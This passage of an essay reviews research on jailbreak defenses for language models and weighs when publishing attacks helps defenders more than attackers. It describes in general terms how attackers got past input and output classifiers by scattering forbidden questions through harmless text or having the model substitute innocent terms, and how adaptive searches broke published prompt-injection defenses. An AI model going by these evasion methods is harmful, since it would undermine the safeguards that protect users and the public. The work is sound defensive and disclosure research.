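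Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers with jailbreak attempts using techniques they had kept out of the training data. These attempts succeeded 86 percent of the time against a Claude model with only its ordinary refusal training, and less than 5 percent with the classifiers added. The classifiers made the model refuse an additional 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic and raised the cost of running it by 23.7 percent.

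People attacked a different, much stricter version. Anthropic invited 405 participants, about 183 of whom were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. The most successful participants mostly exploited the grading, by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless or by drawing out very long answers that earned points through length. But this version refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have sold it. The testing is weak evidence of how the cheaper, more lenient version would have held up against the same people.

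Anthropic's later tests did break the design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses. Some attackers got a forbidden question past the input classifier by scattering its pieces through a longer, harmless text and leaving the model to reassemble them. Others had the model replace sensitive terms with innocent ones in its answer. The output classifier examined the answer without the question, so it could not recognize the substitution.

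These disguises also made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 percent of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3 percent under one such attack and 49 percent under another. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggested that somebody could find a disguise that weakened the model less.

The attack led Anthropic to replace the two classifiers with one that examined the answer together with the question. This took 50% more compute to run, so the researchers had a lightweight classifier check all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a better one. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes while producing its answer, so it adds almost no computation.

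The table gives the results Cunningham and colleagues report. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the old design | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (old design) | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
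| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The large fall in cost is hard to dispute, but the gain in security is less certain because the numbers of jailbreaks are so small. If the final design were as weak as the old one, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about four serious jailbreaks on average, with a more than one-in-ten chance of finding one or none. The designs also guarded different models, and their tests did not all use the same questions. Bounty participants found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions on either of the last two designs, but experts working outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the earlier of the two, using automated tools and substantial effort.

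A developer can also prepare to react quickly after somebody finds a new jailbreak. *Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) proposes using a language model to write many variations on a few examples of the jailbreak, then training a classifier on the variations so that it blocks related attempts as well as the reported wording. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 similarly began with a single report. This kind of defense requires the developer to hear about the attack, but nobody else needs to.

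### Limiting what a successful attack can do

Classifiers and adversarial training are both meant to make attacks fail. A developer can instead assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage. In the earlier example, an assistant reads a web page containing a hidden instruction to forward its user's mail. If the software lets the assistant read pages or send mail, but never both in one task, the hidden instruction can still deceive the model, but the assistant can't forward the mail.

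That rule would also prevent many useful tasks, so researchers have looked for finer ways to divide the work. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues separate planning a task from reading untrusted text. One model plans the steps using only the user's request. Another extracts information from email and web pages but can't take any action. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against fixed rules before anything leaves the system. An attacker who deceives the reading model can't add a step to the plan, but can still make that model return a false summary or a wrong address.

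A developer building such a system has to know that text from strangers can carry instructions, but doesn't need to know which wording currently works. Detailed attacks are still useful for finding mistakes in the design. Sharma and colleagues found that an error in their own system's surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, or fragments of text, after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One participant's apparent universal jailbreak depended on this error rather than on any weakness in the classifiers.

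Limiting a model's permissions does little against a jailbreak that asks only for information, because the answer itself does the harm. The developer can instead try to keep the model from having the information. The UK's AI Security Institute reports early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can prevent a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving harmless ones, though how precisely this works is still unclear. Removing knowledge after training is less reliable. Rando and colleagues point to several studies in which researchers recovered information from a model's parameters after the model had apparently lost it. They add that the knowledge needed for a biological weapon overlaps with ordinary biology, so removing it thoroughly would make the model less useful to honest scientists.

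For open-weight models, the training data is one of the few places where a defense can last, because anyone who downloads the model can switch off its classifiers and remove its refusals.

### Why a defense needs an attack designed against it

A developer who trains a filter to block a hundred known jailbreaks will get a perfect score when testing it on those hundred. That score is almost no help in predicting whether the filter will block a new jailbreak written by someone who has studied it. The defender has to commit to a design first, and the attacker can then look for its weak point. The only test that resembles what a determined attacker would do is therefore an adaptive attack, one designed to get past the specific defense being tested.

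Researchers working on images learned repeatedly that a defense can stop the usual attacks and still leave a model vulnerable. Nicholas Carlini is one of the people who have broken the most defenses. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), he recalls that he, Anish Athalye and David Wagner examined the defenses against adversarial examples that appeared in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The vast majority made the usual attacks fail without making the models any more robust, and slightly modified attacks succeeded.

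The two-pixel image shows how this can happen. The attacker needed to know that brightening the second pixel lowers the total. If the model first rounds each pixel to one decimal place, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the total unchanged, so an attacker who measures the effect of tiny changes can't tell which way to change the pixels. But the altered image with pixels of 0.2 and 0.7 still fools the model. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it during the calculation and find that image as easily as before.

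By 2020 most researchers tried to attack their own defenses. Carlini and three coauthors, including Mądry, picked thirteen defenses that looked interesting and broke all of them. Researchers had already tried adaptive attacks on ten of the thirteen, but those attacks were too weak. Many of the defenses had the same flaw as those of 2018, even though the researchers had argued at length that they did not.

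Carlini blames weak testing of defenses on the difficulty of the work, a shortage of qualified reviewers and the incentives of academic publishing. He doesn't accuse anyone of cheating. Good attacks take time, and a researcher who has spent six months building a defense has little reason to try hard to break it, because a broken defense isn't publishable.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve recent defenses meant to protect language models from jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses, while the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. The fourteen authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which compete with one another. The published result gives any company considering one of these defenses a reason not to rely on it.

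Some of the twelve defenses added instructions to the prompt to remind the model of its real task. Attacks from a standard collection of prompt injections succeeded against two of these defenses as little as 1 percent of the time, but an automated search that kept revising its attacks in response to the model's behavior succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Other defenses trained the model on known attacks. Against one of these, a standard set of attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time, while the search succeeded 96 percent of the time. The search was also tested against four filters that screened for malicious text. It succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against three of them and 71 percent of the time against the fourth.

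Tests of a defense called MELON show how much an attacker gains from persistence and how much from knowing the defense. MELON runs the model twice on the same material, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarize. If the model takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the material rather than the user. The search for attacks succeeded 76 percent of the time without any information about the defense. When the researchers gave it full knowledge of the defense, it soon produced instructions that took effect only in the normal run, and its success rate rose to 95 percent. Secrecy would have helped the defender somewhat, but it would not have stopped most attacks.

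Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks, the participants together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately favored attackers, giving them large amounts of computing power and, in some cases, the filter's own confidence score. They wanted to know whether each defense could fail, not what resources an attack would require. They also tested small filters of a kind that many companies use, not Anthropic's much larger classifiers. They still consider filters useful for stopping casual attackers. The resources an attack requires matter a great deal to a developer deciding whether to release a model, but they have to be measured separately.

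### Have systems become harder to break?

Since late 2023 the UK government has employed specialists who attack leading models before and after release, often at the developers' invitation. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes a report on two years of this testing. The specialists found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, and the answers they got this way were nearly as accurate as those of an equally capable model without safeguards.

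The AI Security Institute compares how two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, withstood attempts to get help with biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes but needed more than 7 hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. The first attack used a weakness that was already public, while the second required the expert to invent a new jailbreak. Part of the gain therefore came from blocking a known attack, so someone who could only copy others' attacks would have failed against the later system.

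This is the best public evidence that knowledge of attacks has improved defenses, but it comes from only two systems, which the institute doesn't name and which may have different makers, and it covers one of the most heavily defended subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a member of the institute, says that getting past safeguards takes about 5 hours of work for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were hardly more resistant. In a public attack competition, general ability explained less than 10 percent of the variation in how well systems' safeguards held, which depended instead on how much effort the developer had put into them.

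Results from 2026 don't show a further rise in the time needed to develop a universal jailbreak. The Decoder reports that the institute needed six hours to develop one that worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for cyberattack requests. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, writes that the institute also found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some within hours, and that OpenAI fixed the ones it had received. The six hours and the earlier seven concern different subjects, so the difference doesn't show a decline. Hacking is probably harder to safeguard against than biological weapons, because so many honest programmers ask questions that resemble an attacker's.

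Attackers have also been automating the work. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems without a person writing each one. Such a tool could make hours of expert time a poor measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak, since an expert has to build the tool only once.

FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Gleave runs, measured the price in dollars instead. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its staff broke known jailbreaks into components, recombined them automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. An attacker with their tools would need about $58 to find one that worked against xAI's Grok 4.5 in every subject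 tested, and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

The toolkit consists of known techniques, so these prices apply to an attacker who invents little. FAR.AI held some attacks back, and it warns that an expert who learned from each attempt could find many more. The institute's results for GPT-5.6 fit this warning, since experts found universal jailbreaks before the launch, while tests with a toolkit of known techniques found none afterwards. OpenAI's repairs in between may explain some of the difference.

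The comparison between developers is more informative than any single price. Some of the attack components that worked against the weaker models came from public forums and code repositories, where FAR.AI says a person could find them in about fifteen minutes. It also says that each weakness it found belongs to a known class that other companies already defend against. All four developers could read about the same attacks, but only two had spent the money to defend against them. Attackers benefited from the public knowledge when targeting the other two.

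Making attacks harder may be worthwhile even if every system eventually breaks. The AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the best models delay the moment when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, giving defenders time to prepare. The delay is limited because other developers will later be able to build equally capable models at lower cost, and some will release the parameters.

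### Is another attack paper worth writing?

Some researchers who study attacks doubt that more papers on them will help much. In a post called *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, Javier Rando complained that work on jailbreaks was turning into a competition for higher scores, and asked researchers to look for new kinds of vulnerability instead. He, Carlini and two others then argued more broadly that the problems have become harder to solve, and that another decade of work may not produce meaningful progress.

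The method of Mądry and colleagues doesn't carry over well to language models because adversarial training needs a strong attack at every step, so the attack has to be automatic and fast. A short calculation finds better attacks on image models than any person could, but the best attacks on language models still come from people, who use role-play, long conversations and persuasion. A developer can't ask a person for a new jailbreak at each of a million training steps, so it has to train on old ones, and each further example of a familiar trick adds less than the one before.

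Measurement is also less reliable. Researchers usually have a language model judge whether an answer was harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that a defense could use the same judge to block answers and would get a perfect score even if it let harmful answers through. Some judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even when the answer is useless. Papers that rely on such scores may report progress in attack or defense that hasn't happened.

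Rando and colleagues also discuss several replies, including the argument that the problems only seem harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. On this view, limiting each pixel to a small change was always artificial, and researchers could invent an equally artificial limit for jailbreaks if they wanted quick results. Rando and colleagues partly agree, and recommend that researchers state in each paper whether they aim to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding. For the second purpose they would prefer narrow problems with exact definitions, though they admit that even the old problem of small changes to images is still largely unsolved after ten years.

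Another reply is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than protecting an image classifier. An image classifier has to give the right answer for every picture, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain answers, whatever the question. Anthropic's classifiers take advantage of this difference. But an attacker can split a dangerous question into several harmless ones, none of which the model should always refuse to answer.

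Supporters of the research can also point to models that are harder to attack than their predecessors. Rando and colleagues answer that most of this progress is against typical attacks and that the worst case has barely improved. The AI Security Institute has since published figures from experts who were looking for the worst case. Those experts still succeeded every time, so the worst case remains bad. But for some subjects and at some companies, finding a jailbreak now takes a specialist most of a working day instead of ten minutes, which is a real improvement.

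The value of another attack paper probably depends on what it attacks. A developer learns little from one more role-play jailbreak against a model without classifiers. Anthropic learned more from attacks that hid questions inside longer texts, which showed that examining questions and answers separately was a mistake, and it changed the design. Papers that break published defenses are also hard to replace. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could misuse their methods, but argue that without them companies would go on relying on defenses that only appear to work. Given the incentives Carlini describes, the people who built those defenses were unlikely to discover the flaws themselves.

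## When should publishing an attack help defenders more than attackers?

Attackers and defenders can read the same paper, so publishing an attack usually helps both. Which side gains more depends on who already knew the attack, who has the skill to use it, and whether anybody can repair the weakness. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) organizes these questions into a framework. The term "offense-defense balance" comes from international relations, where scholars ask whether a weapon such as the machine gun favors attackers or defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe apply it to a piece of knowledge.

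The framework covers only how publication affects deliberate misuse. Scientific progress and public oversight of laboratories are also reasons to publish, so a paper could be worth publishing even if it helps attackers more than defenders.

### Two earlier models of disclosure

Shevlane and Dafoe drew on two earlier models from outside machine learning. One came from the legal scholar Peter Swire, who in 2004 tried to reconcile two slogans. Computer security experts say "there is no security through obscurity", because outsiders who can inspect a system will find its flaws and help repair them. Soldiers in the Second World War heard that "loose lips sink ships".

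Swire proposed asking separately how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, according to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. Publishing the code of open-source software helps defenders a great deal and attackers little. Publishing a map of a minefield helps attackers much more than defenders, because outsiders can tell an army little about where it put its own mines. Swire called cases where both sides gain a lot "information sharing" and cases where neither does "the public domain."

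He also explained why secrecy works better for armies than for software companies. A hidden trap may catch the first soldiers who reach it, but a hacker can probe a firewall thousands of times with almost no effort and learn from each attempt. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) highlights L, the variable in Swire's model for how much an attacker learns from each attack. Secrecy helps most when L is low, as in surveillance, where people who don't notice they are being watched can't learn how the surveillance works.

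L is high for jailbreaks because the attacker sees immediately whether the model answered and can try again. It is lower for a customer who copies a model through thousands of paid queries. If the developer doesn't reveal which patterns of use it looks for, the customer learns only that the account has been closed. This kind of monitoring can probably be kept secret for longer than a jailbreak can.

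*Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) models when a government should publish information that terrorists could use. In the model, the government and the terrorists look for weak points at the same time, and publishing general information speeds up both searches. Publication reduces the expected damage if the government, with help from outside experts, is much better than the terrorists at using the information. For example, Lawrence Wein and Manas Baveja used public test data on fingerprint readers to study the system that checks visitors to the United States. They found that terrorists could evade it by making their fingerprints harder to read. They also found that scanning more fingers when the prints were poor countered this, even if the terrorists knew about the extra scans.

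Shapiro and Siegel treat information about a known weak point separately. Publishing it does less harm if attackers probably know already. For example, anyone in Washington can see that trains carry dangerous chemicals a few blocks from the Capitol. But if airport swabs missed a certain class of explosives, terrorists would need substantial research to find out, so the government should keep that secret.

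The same distinction applies to attacks on models. A jailbreak that works on one company's chatbot concerns a known weak point, and the finder knows whom to tell. The discovery that attackers can exploit systems that check questions and answers separately is more general. Nobody can list in advance every defender who could use it, so private warnings will miss some. Private warnings also do little if the owner doesn't want to pay for a repair. Shapiro and Siegel describe how American nuclear regulators left certain weapons out of the attacks that power plants must be able to repel, because the industry considered the defenses too expensive. Publicity can put pressure on such owners.

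### What attackers gain

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after a dispute about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the larger versions for several months because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. Critics borrowed from software security to argue that malicious users could build such a model themselves and that defenders needed one to study. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version to show how easy it was to build. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers had taken these conclusions from software security without checking whether the conditions behind them also held for AI.

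Publication does little harm if attackers would have had the knowledge anyway, either by discovering the attack themselves or by learning it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. A state may employ researchers who could discover the attack, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging by the most capable attackers alone, since many others have much less skill and computing power.

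Researchers often defend publishing an attack by saying that somebody else will soon publish it. This happened to Carlini (2024), who recalls in *Why I attack* that another group independently published one of his attacks a week after he did. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to disregard the argument and ask what they would want the whole field to do. If everyone expected everyone else to publish, nobody would hold anything back. Their rule makes sense for a conference or company setting policy, but it is less convincing for a researcher who knows that a rival's paper will appear next week, since waiting would give defenders only one more week.

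A publication helps attackers only if they can understand and use it. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without expensive equipment and much more knowledge. Information meant for defenders can also help attackers, for example when the description of a filter shows them how to evade it.

Publishing an attack gives the most help to people of intermediate skill. Suppose three people want to jailbreak a chatbot so that it will write scam letters. The first can't follow a technical paper, so publication changes nothing for him. The second is a competent programmer who could follow the method but would never have invented it, and the paper mainly helps him. The third is an expert who would have found the method within weeks anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe call the middle range of skill the "Goldilocks zone".

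What the researcher publishes determines which attackers it helps. Finished code helps even people with almost no skill. An insight that only a handful of scientists could have had helps even very capable attackers, because they would not have found it themselves. Trained parameters help people who can't afford to train a model.

An attack that is easy to use may still be hard to find. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), which reports a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, defends publication by arguing that secrecy would protect little because any user who can write a prompt can carry out the attack. But publication is especially dangerous when anyone can carry out an attack that few people could have invented, so the argument needs evidence that many people would have found the jailbreak themselves. The researchers did tell OpenAI first, and they removed the harmful examples from the templates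 they printed.

*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that develop over several turns of conversation, names the general approaches that worked, such as presenting a request as academic, because they were already in the literature. It leaves out the exact prompts because ready-made wording could help attackers without much benefit to research.

Researchers can also test how much skill an attack requires. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes the automated technique that the AI Security Institute announced in February. The researchers left important details out of the paper and released no code. They then watched experienced research engineers try to rebuild the method from the paper, and concluded that an attacker would need substantial further research and development.

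*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) argues instead for releasing code when appropriate, on the grounds that criminals will always find time to rebuild an attack, while defenders are busy and need clear material to work from. That is plausible when an attack is simple and worth a lot of money. But the engineers' experience suggests that withholding code can still delay attackers when the method is complicated.

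AI models are changing how much skill an attack requires. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Anthropic's Mythos turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, while the company's previous flagship produced only two. Such a tool could help less skilled attackers use published findings, which makes publication more dangerous, but it could also help them find more flaws on their own, which makes withholding findings less useful. These figures concern ordinary software, and the effect depends on who has access to the model. Anthropic initially restricted it to roughly 50 organizations so that they could repair their products first.

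### What defenders gain

How much publishing an attack helps defenders also depends on what they already know. A warning is valuable if a system has many hidden weaknesses, as language models do, but redundant if a technology can be misused in only one obvious way. The *ADVERSA* study notified no developer before publication, because the approaches it used were widely known. But a developer can know about a kind of attack without knowing that its current model is vulnerable to it. FAR.AI's tests of four leading models showed that some companies had not defended against well-known kinds of jailbreak, so a specific warning could still have been useful to them.

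Publishing an attack may also lead more people to look for a defense, but there is some reason not to assume that it will. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, analyzed 1,162 citations in 16 surveys of AI security and counted 1.24 attack papers for every defense paper. The count doesn't show how many defenses each attack prompted, and companies often build defenses without writing a paper.

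Having more people look for a defense will not help if no good defense exists. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a weakness is superficial or part of how the system works, whether defenders can detect the attack, and whether the attack would overwhelm any defense. If scientists in the 1960s had published centrifuge designs for enriching uranium, more countries could have built nuclear weapons, but the designs would not have helped anyone build better bunkers.

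Some weaknesses in machine learning also come from the basic design. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) considers what would happen if such weaknesses were listed in the public catalog that security staff use to track software flaws. The entry for a flaw in a learning algorithm itself might contain only general advice, and security staff would struggle to work out which of their systems had used the algorithm.

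Even when a defense exists, it still has to reach the systems at risk. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only simple countermeasure that worked completely was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks building by building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Software can have the same problem when one program contains another. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) gives the example of JBoss, a component hidden inside dozens of consumer programs, often in a version that nobody had updated or could update.

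Ordinary software flaws are much easier to fix. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers are also fairly likely to find such flaws themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think there is a reasonable case for publishing software flaws, at least once the software's maker has had time to write a patch.

### Attacks on people and attacks on models

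They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Most of their examples involve people using AI against other people. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the phone. The deception worked because people recognize one another by voice, a habit that can't be patched like software and that few would want to give up. Software might detect an artificial voice, but someone would have to monitor phone calls, and false alarms would interrupt genuine ones. Attackers can also train their fakes to get past the detector.

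Much of this pessimism doesn't carry over to attacks on models. When someone publishes a jailbreak or an adversarial example, the weakness is in software that a company can change. If the company blocks a jailbreak that produces scam letters, the public doesn't have to change how it reads its mail. Shevlane and Dafoe also suspected that large technology companies would often discover the relevant knowledge themselves, so publication would help them less. But outsiders regularly find jailbreaks that developers have missed.

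Shevlane and Dafoe's doubts about repairs still apply here, in a weaker form. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked what the equivalent of patching would be for an AI system. Musser and colleagues note that companies often adjust their own copies of a model, and that a repair developed for one version may not work on another. They also expect owners who can't remove a weakness to leave the system online and try to limit the damage. Even a perfect repair protects nobody if a swindler can get the same scam letter from an unrestricted open-weight model, and the recipients then face the social problem that Shevlane and Dafoe described.

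### A worked example

Some of these factors can favor publishing an attack while others weigh against it, so it helps to put numbers on them. The following model is an original illustration, not part of Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, and all its numbers are invented.

Attackers who know a method cause harm *h* each month. If a researcher publishes the method, all attackers learn it immediately, and after *t* months the developer has a fix that removes a share *f* of the harm. If the researcher stays silent, the attackers know the method anyway with probability *q*, and the developer finds and fixes the weakness later, after *t′* months. After *T* months the developer retires the model and the harm ends.

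Harm if published = *h* [ *t* + (1 − *f*)(*T* − *t*) ]

Expected harm if kept silent = *q* · *h* [ *t′* + (1 − *f*)(*T* − *t′*) ]

Let *h* be 1, so the results are in months of full harm. The model stays in use for 24 months, and attackers have a 50 percent chance of knowing the method even if the researcher doesn't publish it. The fix comes after 1 month if the researcher publishes and after 18 months otherwise.

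Suppose the fix removes 95 percent of the harm. Publication then causes one month of full harm and 23 months at 5 percent, which equals 1 + 0.05 × 23 = 2.15 months of full harm. Silence causes 18 months of full harm and 6 months at 5 percent, or 18.3, but only if attackers know the method. There is a 50 percent chance that they do, so the expected harm is 9.15. The table also shows the results for less effective fixes.

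| Share of harm the fix removes | Harm if published | Expected harm if kept silent |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.15 | 9.15 |
| 60% | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| 10% | 21.7 | 11.7 |

With these numbers, publication is better if the fix removes more than 60 percent of the harm. With the best fix in the table, publication is better if the chance that attackers already know the method is above about 12 percent, and with the worst fix, only if that chance is above 93 percent.

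In this model, publication makes the harm start sooner and, if the fix is good, end sooner. Something similar happens with ordinary software. Researchers who compared two ways of disclosing flaws reported on a London School of Economics blog that attacks started sooner after full disclosure but also ended sooner, and that the total number of attacks was about the same.

### Publishing what nobody can fix

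Carlini argues that a researcher who finds a weakness with no good fix should usually publish it, whereas the last row of the table suggests keeping quiet. He places weaknesses on a spectrum by how hard they are to fix. Patchable weaknesses, such as a flaw in a website, are at the easy end because the owner can remove them and prevent further exploitation. He would give the owner time to do this before publishing.

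A break in AES, a widely used encryption standard, would be at the other end. The world could switch to another standard, but anyone who had already downloaded old encrypted messages could read them. Carlini would publish such a discovery quickly, because the longer it stays secret, the more people will trust a system that doesn't protect them.

His argument depends on users being able to react to a warning even when the developer can't repair anything, which the calculation omits. With the fix that removes 10 percent, publication causes 1 unit of harm in the first month and 20.7 units afterwards. Suppose the warning persuades enough people to stop relying on the system to remove 60 percent of that later harm. The 20.7 units fall to 8.28, and the total falls from 21.7 to 9.28, which is less than the 11.7 units that result from silence. Publication is the better choice only if warnings remove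 at least 48 percent of the later harm.

Carlini himself has kept quiet about a flaw that users could do nothing about. As a first-year student at Berkeley, he found a flaw in the university's enrollment system that would have let him change other students' enrollment or withdraw them from the university. The system was so old that everyone who had built it had left. Students had to use it, and no other university was likely to adopt it. Publishing the flaw would have shown attackers what to do without helping students protect themselves, so he said nothing for four years.

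A published attack is most useful as a warning when the people at risk chose to use the system. If a company learns that its protection against prompt injection doesn't work, it can stop giving its assistant access to email. The recipient of a scam letter has no such choice, because she never used the model that wrote it. Someone else would have to act for her, as Anthropic did when it switched off Fable 5 after the government's order. If nobody can fix a jailbreak, publishing it is likely to increase the harm unless the developer or the authorities then restrict the model.

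Attacks on academic defenses rarely raise this difficulty, because few people use the defenses yet. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) broke thirteen of them. Carlini and his coauthors said they knew of no system in use that relied on any of these defenses. The monthly harm *h* was therefore close to zero, and the warning came before anyone depended on the defenses. They acknowledged that somebody could use their methods against a real system, but expected the paper to help people who design defenses much more than attackers.

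### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation allows only full publication or complete silence. Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, objected to the same simplification in discussions of Swire's work, because supporters of disclosure don't propose to publish every detail. Under coordinated disclosure, attackers have only a 50 percent chance of knowing the method during the first month, before the fix. This lowers the harm from 2.15 to 1.65 with the good fix, but only from 21.7 to 21.2 with the poor one. An embargo therefore helps little when the developer can't do much with the time, which supports Carlini's advice.

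If the researcher warns the developer and never publishes, the harm with the good fix falls further, to about 1.08. But this calculation covers only one system, and publishing can still be worthwhile because others can learn from the attack. Carlini thinks it is important to publish when a flaw belongs to a new class, so that other developers don't make the same mistake. Attackers also learn from published attacks. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that an impractical attack can lead to later papers that make it practical, so they would judge a line of research by where it is likely to lead.

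Attackers may also have other methods. Shapiro and Siegel point out that protecting one target can lead terrorists to choose another. If a jailbreaker can quickly switch to a different jailbreak, blocking the published one prevents less harm than a test of the fix would suggest.

The calculation also keeps the chance that attackers know a method constant, though it should grow with time. A single expected value gives the same weight to thousands of small frauds and to a tiny chance of a biological attack, although many people would accept more secrecy to avoid the biological attack. Secrecy also makes research harder to check. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), which tested AI on undisclosed software flaws, withholds the targets and the instructions for exploiting them, and acknowledges that others therefore can't fully repeat the tests.

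The calculation also does not predict what a company will do. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, a later article by Swire treated the effect of disclosure on security separately from its effect on a company's market position. A developer might keep a harmless jailbreak secret to avoid embarrassment, or publish a dangerous one to show that its own model resists it.

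### Hosted models, open-weight models and released data

Most commercial chatbots are hosted models, which run on servers that the developer controls. The developer can add a classifier or change the model once, and every user gets the repair immediately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak. The time to a fix, *t*, is then short, and a private warning before publication is usually worthwhile. The size of *f* is less certain. A filter that recognizes only the reported wording may stop people who copy it from the paper but not those who can rephrase it. If the attack also works on other companies' models, researchers may need to warn several developers privately.

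Developers of hosted models can also block people who use the models to carry out attacks. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed published prototypes of AI agents that carry out cyberattacks and found that at least 21, or 39 percent, came with source code that anyone could download. Nobody can recall that code, but if it needs a hosted model to work, the model's developer can still screen its requests and refuse them.

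The developer of an open-weight model can release an improved version, but it can't change or delete the copies that people have downloaded. The effect of publishing an attack therefore depends on who runs the copy. Suppose a researcher discovers a prompt injection that works on an open-weight model that a company uses to answer its mail. The company wants to fix the problem, and once it hears of the attack it can install a new version or add a filter. But thousands of companies may run the model, and the researcher doesn't know who they are. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* recommends warning affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication where coordinated disclosure is possible and, for open-weight models, making a best effort to warn the developer or the platform that distributes the model. Publication may be the only way to reach everyone else who runs it.

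If the attack removes the model's refusals, however, the attacker runs the copy and will never install the repair. In the calculation, *f* is zero for that copy and a warning changes nothing. Publication then adds harm in proportion to the chance that attackers didn't already know the method. If there was a 95 percent chance that they knew it, publication would raise the expected harm over 24 months from 22.8 to 24. If the chance was 10 percent, the expected harm would rise from 2.4 to 24. Methods for removing refusals are already widely available, so publishing another probably makes little difference. Publishing a way to restore dangerous knowledge that the developer had deliberately removed from a model would be much more serious. Developers would still need to hear about it before releasing their next model, since they can't repair it afterwards, but a researcher could tell them privately.

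Hosted models are easier to repair, but that isn't a reason for everyone to prefer them. Educated Guesswork (2026), in a draft on AI security policy, points out that users of hosted models have to send their data to the provider and trust it not to misuse that data. Attacks also transfer between models, so a researcher may need to warn the developers of hosted models before publishing an attack on an open-weight model.

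Data that people have already released are even harder to protect. Suppose a researcher finds a way to undo the changes that a tool like Glaze makes to protect artists' pictures. The tool's maker can improve it for new pictures, but other people may already have copies of the old ones. Carlini argues that the researcher should publish at once in such cases, because most of the possible damage to the old pictures has already happened and a warning will at least keep new users from relying on the tool.

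Whether he is right in the short run depends on how fast the tool is gaining users. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 artists have used the tool and 100 more start each month. If the researcher publishes now and nobody else starts using it, attackers can copy the styles of those 1,000 artists. If the researcher stays silent for two years, the tool will have 3,400 users. With a 50 percent chance that attackers find the method themselves, the expected number of artists who lose their protection is 1,700, so publishing is better. If only 20 artists start each month, the tool will have 1,480 users after two years and the expected number falls to 740, so silence is better.

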